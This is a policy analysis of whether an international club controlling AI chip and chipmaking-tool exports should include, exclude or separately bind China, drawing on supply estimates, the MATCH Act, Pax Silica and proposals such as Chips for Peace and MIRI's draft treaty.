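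An informal club could start sooner and still use tacit acceptance, with members free to opt out of individual entries on the control list. It could also let a large majority suspend a member that broke its commitments, so that one friendly government could not block the suspension. The founders would do best to settle these rules before inviting a rival, and they would also find it easier to agree on a suspension rule while no member expected to be its first target.

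## What a compute club would be for and what China would bring to it

A compute club would be a supplier club for AI chips, the machines that make them, or both. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The club's founders can choose its rules, but the rules they need depend on its purpose. If the purpose is to slow China's AI industry, China is the target and cannot be a member. If it is to keep large amounts of compute from terrorists, criminals or unsafe developers anywhere, excluding China leaves a gap because China is a supplier. If it is to enforce limits that the great powers accept for themselves, the club cannot work without China.

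For now, a club without China would lack only a small part of the world's supply of AI chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia, and about a third of Huawei's chips contain foreign memory. China has far more power over the supply of critical minerals, and it has used that power against governments that restrict its access to technology.

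### Three purposes, one control list

According to SIPRI, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2018 to keep American technology out of the Chinese armed forces and to stay ahead of China. A club founded for these reasons would resemble COCOM, and its members would withhold chips and chipmaking machines from China. Leaving China out would not reduce the club's coverage of suppliers, because China would be the buyer.

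Such a club would depend on its members, including the United States, restraining their own sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. It is unclear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200, one of the chips approved. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as the older H100, so if most of the chips were H200s, six months of approvals covered about as much compute as Huawei will make in all of 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea have little reason to give up sales to China while Washington licenses chips on that scale.

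The second purpose calls for controls that, like those of the existing clubs, don't single out any country. Members would license large sales, check who will use the chips, and tell one another whom they have refused. China would matter because it could sell to buyers whom other members had refused, but it is also a very large buyer. If a compute club copied Wassenaar's refusal notices, which leave out sales between members, its members would stop reporting refused sales to China once China joined.

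The third purpose would take the club beyond what the four existing ones do. Supplier clubs regulate exports, which would not be enough if the great powers agreed to cap the compute used in any one training run. A chip that SMIC makes in Shanghai for a data centre in Inner Mongolia never crosses a border. The club would therefore need rules on what members do at home, and it would need China as a member because China uses compute, even if it exported no chips. Control over the supply chain could still help, because chips are easier to count when only a few factories make them.

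The same control list could serve all three purposes, because they differ in which buyers the members refuse. A club could therefore announce the second purpose and pursue the first. China could reasonably suspect any US-led club of doing this, given the two reasons for the existing American controls.

### Who supplies what in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the production and density figures in this table. It compares chips by converting their processing performance into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

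| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States): 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s | Huawei: 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan): 224 million transistors per square millimetre in the process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips | SMIC: 113 million in its best mass-produced process |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and the smaller XMC: enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips |
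| Lithography, which prints the circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | No comparable machine likely until after 2030 |

Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the American controls estimates 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. It assumes Huawei makes two million chips this year and four million next year, figures it calls very aggressive.

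Both estimates compare only Huawei and Nvidia. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese firms also design AI chips, as do AMD and Google in the United States. If the other Chinese firms together matched Huawei's output and Nvidia were the only producer outside China, China's share of the total would be about 7%, and the true share is probably lower.

Reviewers also disagree about how good Huawei's chips are. Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of this year's output, between the H100 and the H200. Epoch AI puts a sister model with the same processor at about half the H100's speed on 8-bit calculations. The disagreement matters little for a club, because even if every Huawei chip equalled an H100, Huawei's total would be only 6.5% of Nvidia's.

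SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic. It puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which it calls a conservative estimate. If SMIC used all of its capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. But that counts only the processors, and Epoch AI finds that the shortage is in memory. *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, by the market research firm TrendForce, describes China's access to advanced fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (joining processor and memory in one unit) as severely constrained.

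### What China still gets from abroad

Epoch AI divides Huawei's expected output for 2026 by the source of its memory:

- 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can make
- 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 use newly smuggled foreign memory

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of it before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile this year. Huawei's main chip of 2025 also contained processors made by TSMC.

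China's dependence on foreign tools is harder to measure. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China's market for chipmaking equipment was worth $49 billion in 2025, and names Naura and AMEC as domestic toolmakers, but that figure does not separate Chinese tools from foreign ones. What SMIC can produce is a better indicator. It has no EUV machines, so it uses older ones and exposes each layer of a chip several times, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to remain about half as dense as TSMC's until 2030.

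China's exports of AI chips are probably very small, though none of these estimates gives a volume. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and leads a government-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But Huawei has few chips to spare. The same article reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data centre. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

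### How much coverage the club would lose without China

A club that included the United States and its allies but not China would cover more than 90% of the world's new AI compute. That figure overstates how well the club would serve the second purpose, because a refused buyer needs a certain number of chips rather than a share of the market. Epoch AI notes that training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. An order equal to 50,000 H100s would take about 6% of Huawei's output for 2026, so Huawei could fill it. An order equal to two million would exceed two years of Huawei's output at that rate.

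Without China, the club could already stop the largest buyers, but not a smaller one that China had decided to supply. At present China is short of chips itself, so each one it exports is one that a Chinese developer goes without. This shortage probably restrains Chinese exports more than a promise to a club would, but it is a less reliable restraint when the Chinese government particularly wants to help the buyer, as it helped Pakistan with reactors.

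The answer changes if China's output grows, as these scenarios from Epoch AI show.

| Scenario | Huawei's yearly output, in H100 equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Less than 4% |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory as domestic | About 11 million | About 11% |
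| 2030, very rapid growth of Chinese memory production | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

Epoch AI considers smuggling on the scale of the third scenario implausible. In the second scenario, China's memory industry grows quickly, but Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. It would also get 9 times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly 3 times. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

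In the 2030 scenario China would remain a minor supplier by share, but Huawei alone would make between half and four-fifths as much compute as Nvidia does in 2026. It could fill an order for the equivalent of 50,000 H100s more than 200 times over. Chinese demand will also grow, so China might still use the chips itself. But a club with the second purpose would depend much more on China's choices than it would now.

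These forecasts assume that other countries keep withholding memory and EUV machines. China's small share is partly a result of those controls, so offering it easier access to tools as an inducement to join would increase its capacity to backfill if it later broke its promises. Excluding China is also risky. Douglas Fuller, in the volume by Qiao-Franco and colleagues, describes how Huawei has helped Chinese firms build supply chains that sanctions cannot reach. He suggests that the American controls may end up producing a more capable Chinese industry, though on Epoch AI's figures that would take until at least the 2030s.

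### China's leverage through critical minerals

In minerals, unlike in chips, China is the dominant supplier, with what SIPRI calls de facto monopolies in critical materials. Since 2023 it has required export licences for a growing number of them. Most of these rules name no country. The exceptions mainly concern the United States and Japan. China banned all dual-use exports to US military users in December 2024 and to Japanese military users in January 2026.

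| Announced | Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling dual-use goods to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths | China began issuing general licences in late 2025 |
| October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, some of which also apply to foreign companies | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

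Chipmakers use several of the critical minerals covered by China's export bans, and the first ban was widely seen as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The founders of a club aimed at China should therefore expect a similar response. It would hurt some members more than others, which would give China a way to divide them.

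China has paused its measures rather than repealing them, so the threat remains. The first pauses lasted a year, and in November 2026 the commerce ministry extended them by only two months, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) report. The ordinary licence requirements still apply. They also give the ministry information, because it asks applicants how they will use the materials and has requested photographs of production lines.

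Each time China uses this leverage, it gives other countries a stronger reason to find new suppliers, as American officials are urging them to do. The leverage also does not supply the memory and lithography machines that China lacks, though it gives China something it could trade for them. China's most valuable contribution to a compute club might be a steady supply of minerals, but a control list for chips would not require this, so other members would have to negotiate it separately.

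### What China says about supplier clubs

China has taken its case against the clubs to the United Nations three times. The General Assembly passed the first resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, in 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Around the time of the second, in 2022, Chinese diplomats left open the possibility of alternatives to the existing clubs. The third, in December 2024, was milder and asked for little more than guiding principles. In an October 2024 working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the aims were to strengthen the UN's role and protect every state's right to use science and technology peacefully.

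China's latest full statement is the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office published on 27 November 2025. It stresses China's active part in the NSG and has a new chapter on leading security governance in emerging fields. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, the chapter covers AI and technology controls, which China's 1995 and 2005 white papers did not. The government also criticises "small yards with high fences", a reference to Washington's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. The Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) takes this criticism to include groups that coordinate export controls, and concludes that China now wants to design the rules for arms control as well as take part in it.

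China condemns the kind of club that would serve the first purpose. When the United States tightened its chip rules again in November 2026, the Chinese government called the change coercion and interference, according to Deutschlandfunk. The second purpose is more compatible with China's stated principles, since China justifies its own mineral controls as a way to keep materials out of foreign weapons. It would probably want a link to the UN and guaranteed access for developing countries. But China's practice does not match its principles well. SIPRI's researchers think other states should ask China how it would balance non-proliferation against fair access and its own unilateral controls. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether China objects to all supplier clubs or only to those in which it has no say.

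### Where the nuclear and Wassenaar comparisons fail

AI chips are harder to control than reactors because there are far more of them and they are easier to resell. China has built or begun seven power reactors for Pakistan in more than 30 years, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 alone. A reactor stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it, but a chip can change hands several times after a government has approved its sale, which makes refusing a licence less effective. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that as many as 240,000 Nvidia chips may have reached China despite the American controls. Most AI chips also go to ordinary businesses, so a club could not refuse sales by default, as nuclear suppliers do when a buyer doesn't accept full-scope safeguards.

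Unlike the nuclear and chemical clubs, a compute club would also have no treaty defining what it should prevent. Kolja Brockmann, in a SIPRI paper on exports of AI software and data, points out that states have never codified which military and security uses of AI pose overriding risks. An official considering a large order for chips lacks the same guidance. A club with the second purpose would have to decide for itself what makes a developer unsafe, and China and the United States might well disagree.

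Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres, so they may not need to import the chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restricts data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. None of the five countries belongs to Wassenaar. A compute club of chip suppliers only would leave out the places where much of the evasion happens.

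The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. The National reported that Nvidia stopped shipments to South-East Asia within ten days of the new rule's announcement. That took only one government and one company, whereas Wassenaar might have debated the same restriction for years. Washington still needs South Korea's cooperation on memory and the Netherlands' on lithography, but formal voting rules would matter less there than in the older clubs. If the Dutch government chose to let ASML sell its machines, the other members could not make up for the loss of its cooperation by outvoting it.

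This concentration also limits what can be learned from Wassenaar's experience with Russia. The other members could work around Russia's veto without losing much because Russia is not a significant supplier of the chips and quantum computers concerned. If China vetoed a control in a compute club and the others adopted it anyway, the control would not cover a country that makes the item. That would hardly matter for the most advanced chips in 2026, but it would matter more as China's output grew.

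## Proposals to leave China out of a compute club, to include it, or to bind it by a separate agreement

No government appears to have publicly proposed a compute club with China as a member, and the plans that include China come from researchers. The arrangements that governments have made or are considering all leave China out, and none is yet a full supplier club. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate their controls on chipmaking tools without a published agreement. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition founded in December 2025, has no control list. The MATCH Act, which the US Congress may pass within weeks, would make allies copy American controls without giving them a vote. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 to discuss the dangers of AI, but their reported agreements don't cover the supply of chips.

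### The 2023 arrangement on chipmaking tools

The closest thing to a compute club so far is an understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, the three main suppliers of advanced chipmaking tools. According to The Diplomat (2023), Washington lobbied its allies for months before announcing its chip controls in October 2022, but did not win their agreement in time. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019, which Vaughan and Feng attribute to pressure from the first Trump administration. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with Washington to tighten their controls. That year the Dutch extended theirs to the most capable of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment.

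The three governments have no joint decision rule. Each writes its own control list and decides on its own licences, so China would have nothing to veto. Any of the three can also loosen its controls without asking the others.

The main objection to the controls is that they cover too little. Most DUV machines could still be sold to China, and Chinese chipmakers bought many of them. Chinese chipmakers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese plants now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

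The arrangement does cover the machines China most needs. Chinese chipmakers can make advanced chips with older tools, but industry insiders quoted in the same article say only about 40% of those chips are usable, half the usual rate. An analyst at the brokerage Bernstein thinks the chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. Three suppliers have kept this narrow control in place for more than three years, though they disagree about widening it.

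### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to widen these controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies its main targets as ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make well enough, or in sufficient volume to meet 75% of their own demand. The list has to include all immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind.
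2. The departments ask each ally that makes such tools to stop selling them to China. Plants that foreign companies already own there are exempt. The ally also has to stop supplying and servicing the plants of certain Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC.
3. Within 150 days, the departments certify to Congress either that the ally has complied or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is taking concrete steps.
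4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies American controls to the ally's exports. It can claim authority over any foreign tool with American content, however little.
5. The department may lift these controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones. If the ally later weakens them, the department has to reimpose its own within 60 days of that finding.

If Trump signed the bill in late December, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the extended deadline in late August. Wassenaar can take up to three years to add an entry. The bill would be faster because it sets allies a deadline instead of giving them a vote, and Washington alone would judge whether their controls were equivalent.

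The Dutch government rejected the US MATCH Act in November. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the government considers the provisions on foreign exports "unacceptable", prefers to decide case by case, and argues that export controls work best when countries cooperate voluntarily. IO+ warns that the ultimatum could damage trust in Wassenaar. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect such an effort to fail unless Washington resumes negotiations with its partners.

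There are economic objections too. ASML earned a third of its revenue in China in 2025, and its finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing would cut total revenue by 14–15%. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more of them. A ban would encourage Chinese toolmakers, whose share of their home market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

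The bill's supporters reply that SMIC uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors, so leaving the machines uncontrolled defeats much of the purpose of the controls. They have a good point about the past three years, but a ban on new sales would now come late, because China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Restricting servicing would matter more, because without ASML's maintenance, Chinese plants would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. One lithography veteran expects a Chinese company would then hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

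The MATCH Act would also make a later agreement with China harder. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes controls written into law as almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can change its own rules at will. The Senate text lets the Commerce Department lift controls on an ally's exports but doesn't provide for relaxing them in return for a Chinese commitment. It also sets the day the bill becomes law as the date for assessing what China can make, so a tool could stay on the list long after Chinese companies had learned to build it.

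By early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. The texts had changed little, but Congress had not yet voted on the package.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica has far more members than the 2023 arrangement. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in June, including the EU, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and several Gulf and Latin American states. They cooperate on the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

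Pax Silica's founding declaration does not bind its signatories to anything. The Elcano Royal Institute's paper *Pax Silica* calls it a declaration of intent that introduces no new policies on semiconductors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that it came with no licensing requirements. The group has no voting rule because its members do not yet have anything to vote on.

The declaration does not name China, and members apparently found even indirect references difficult. The text in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, published at the launch, calls for protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website omits this phrase, changes "coercive dependencies" to "excessive dependencies", and no longer describes overcapacity as "state-backed".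 Neither text explains the changes, but some governments probably wanted to join without signing a document against China.

On 15 November 2026, ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They plan five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. They also define sensitive technologies as those whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would bring, among other things, a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. A control list could start from this definition, but the signatories named no items.

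Two of the most important suppliers are missing from the ten. The Netherlands did not sign, although The National had counted it as a member in June, and Taiwan attended the founding summit only as a guest. If the ten adopted a control list, it would not bind the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, which license exports by ASML and TSMC.

Membership has not made Washington trust its partners' controls either. The day after Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department listed it among five countries where advanced chips were unusually likely to reach unauthorised buyers, and required licences for sales there.

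Pax Silica does not control anything, which is the obvious objection to treating it as a compute club. Its defenders could answer that shared definitions and working groups are a sensible first step, and that these are easier to agree on without a rival as a member. India's entry supports the claim that agreement is easier without a rival. India was left out at the launch but had joined by the following June, whereas it has waited more than ten years to join the NSG, where China has a veto. But joining Pax Silica requires very little of a government, so the group's growth doesn't show that its members would accept common limits on their sales.

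### Starting with allies and admitting China later

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a more demanding club two years earlier. Its members would accept three commitments:

- regulate their own development of the most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes
- share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries
- keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk AI, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

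The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the club, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the commitments. Members would negotiate safety standards, which a central organisation would publish and each member would write into its own law. Inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that failed to comply could lose its membership and with it access to advanced chips.

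O'Keefe does not choose a voting rule, though he wants procedures that restrain the most powerful members. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join, but writes that if China built an independent chip industry, the club "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

Admitting China later would let the founders settle the rules first, as the NSG's members had done before China joined in 2004. But O'Keefe would punish rule-breaking by cutting off access to chips, which deters only a state that needs them, and by his test China would join once it could make its own. The club's influence over China would therefore be weakest once China's membership became necessary.

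One reply is that China might still want to join because it fears an AI catastrophe as much as others do. O'Keefe cites China's early openness to preventing one. The founders could also set China's terms of entry now, while it still depends on foreign memory chips and chipmaking tools, and offer access to both in stages as it complied. But that access would also increase China's capacity to supply chips to buyers the club had refused.

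The plan faces a more immediate problem in the United States, which O'Keefe expected to lead by regulating its own AI developers. After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Another obstacle, which O'Keefe foresaw, is that governments may be too lenient with their leading companies and with AI they develop for their own security services.

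*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar condition but does not choose members by their political system. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI. The NSG's requirement of full-scope safeguards likewise makes supply depend on what a buyer does at home. China could qualify as a buyer on these terms without getting a vote on the rules.

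The nuclear record suggests two weak points. Suppliers would want to exempt contracts they had already signed, as France did in 1975 and China did for Pakistan, and they would have to agree on who decides whether an exception applies. A condition on imports also has less effect on a country as its own chip production grows.

### Limits that Washington and Beijing would enforce together

The most ambitious plan that includes China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues on its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would limit the computation used to train AI systems and ban research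 that brings superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) closer. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how they were used.

Limits of this kind cannot work without China. A formal veto would matter little, because either leading power could end the agreement by leaving it.

The plan's strongest point is that it relies on verification as well as promises. The NSG's members never settled whether old contracts covered China's later reactors in Pakistan, but IAEA inspectors can check the reactors themselves. Counting the chips in a data centre could give a similarly clear answer.

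Critics can object that such checks would show each side where the other keeps its computing power and how it uses it, which is more than any existing supplier club reveals. Supporters would answer that both governments accept this exposure because neither would limit itself without proof that the other had too. If the technology proves reliable, inspectors could also check whether a chip was training a forbidden system and learn nothing else about its use. O'Keefe, who considers similar methods, warns that nobody yet knows how well they would withstand a determined state.

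A larger objection is that neither government wants the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Trump believes the United States leads China in AI by at least a year, and said of sharing the technology that he was "not looking to open it up". A government that thinks it is winning has little reason to accept a common limit unless it also sees danger in winning.

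### Refusing the same buyers without sharing a club

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China share a narrower interest in keeping terrorists and other rogue actors from obtaining AI that could help them build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. Washington, Moscow and Beijing cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. The paper calls for governments to guard AI chips as they guard nuclear material, by tracking the chips and stopping smugglers.

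The United States and China could pursue this aim through separate national controls. China would not need a seat in an allied club, and the United States could go on withholding its best chips from China. Each government could refuse a terrorist group's order without telling the other how it had learned of it.

The two governments would struggle to agree on who counts as a rogue actor. Both would readily refuse a terrorist group with no state behind it, but agreeing on Iran and North Korea would be harder, as Russia's arms trade with both since 2022 suggests. China's reactor sales to Pakistan also show that a powerful supplier can regard a buyer as a partner when others consider it a risk. Supporters could reply that even a short list of barred buyers would be useful, because a small group needs far fewer chips than a state does. But either government could drop its controls at any time,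 and the other might not notice.

An allied club could leave China out and try to get a firmer commitment from it through a separate agreement. The allies would first agree on their own controls, then offer China something, perhaps licences for older chips or tools, in return for a promise to refuse the same buyers. They could also ask for a steady supply of minerals. The precedent is the series of missile pledges that China gave Washington between 1992 and 2000.

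China complied only partly with those pledges, and the risk that it would do so again is the main weakness of this approach. But a broken promise does less harm to a club when the country that made it is not a member, because the allies could withdraw their licences without China's consent.

### What China could block, learn and change

If China stayed out of any of these plans, it could still supply a small number of AI chips, enough for some buyers but not for the largest ones. The plans differ more in how much power and information they would give China.

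| Plan | What China could block | What China would learn | Who could change the rules later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 arrangement on tools | Nothing | Little beyond the published controls | Each of the three governments, for its own exporters |
| MATCH Act | Nothing | Little beyond the published controls | Mainly the US Congress |
| Pax Silica | Nothing | Little beyond the published texts | The participants, though no rules bind them yet |
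| Chips for Peace | Nothing at first; after admission, it depends on the voting rule | After admission, the results of inspections that members share | The members, including China once admitted |
| MIRI's draft agreement | In practice everything, by withdrawing | Where other members' chips are and whether they obey the limits | The members, but no change could last without both leading powers |
| Separate controls on rogue actors | Nothing in American rules | Only what Washington chose to share | Each government alone |
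| Allied club with a Chinese promise | Nothing inside the club | The buyers it was asked to refuse | The allies for their own list; both sides for the promise |

If the main aim is to stop backfilling, the allied club with a Chinese promise does best on these tests. China would promise to restrain its exports, but it would have no veto and the club could limit what it learns. This arrangement cannot replace MIRI's draft if the aim is to cap AI training inside China and the United States, because China would not accept such a cap without a matching American one.

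It also depends on the allies having something to offer and being free to offer it. American policy in late 2026 is making both less likely.

### American chip sales to China in late 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute sees this as a policy of maintaining a moving gap, in which China may buy chips that a newer generation has overtaken and the revenue helps American companies develop the next one. The institute describes the decision as a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rather than to Xi. If so, the United States gave away one of its best inducements without getting a promise about Chinese exports in return.

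Attitudes in Washington then hardened. Nvidia says it no longer sells H200s to China, but it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, or in any of 21 other countries including Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

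The rule uses American law to do much of what a club aimed at China would do by agreement. No other government can veto it, but it works only while the world's data centres depend on American chips, and the next administration could repeal it. The rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's attempted worldwide licensing system, which the department had never enforced.

The two bills that accompany the MATCH Act would reduce the administration's freedom to sell chips. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Senate proposals to let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China and to have the Commerce Department track chips to prevent diversion. Tracking would help with almost any of the plans above, including those that include China. Congressional review would make it harder for a president to offer chips in a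 negotiation, though it might make an offer that passed review more credible.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they set up a dialogue on AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence") "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and planned the next exchange for no later than November.

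Such a channel could help a compute club even if China stayed outside it. If a smuggler diverted a large shipment of chips, or a group used them in an attack, officials would have someone to call. But the fact sheet does not mention export controls, and an exchange of views does not commit either side to refuse a buyer.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts and adds that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales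 of advanced AI chips to China.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not specify them. Bessent's account suggests a narrower agreement. It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange separately or counted the leaders' conversation as that exchange.

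Chips remained in dispute. The American rule on data centres had come out three days before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over it despite the leaders' warm words. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce and China's pause on some of its rare earth controls both run until 10 January 2027, so minerals give the two sides an early reason to negotiate again.

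In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to coordinate rules and give more countries access to AI, not to control chip exports. A compute club would have to restrict supply to someone, and neither the United States nor China has publicly suggested that the two countries do that together.
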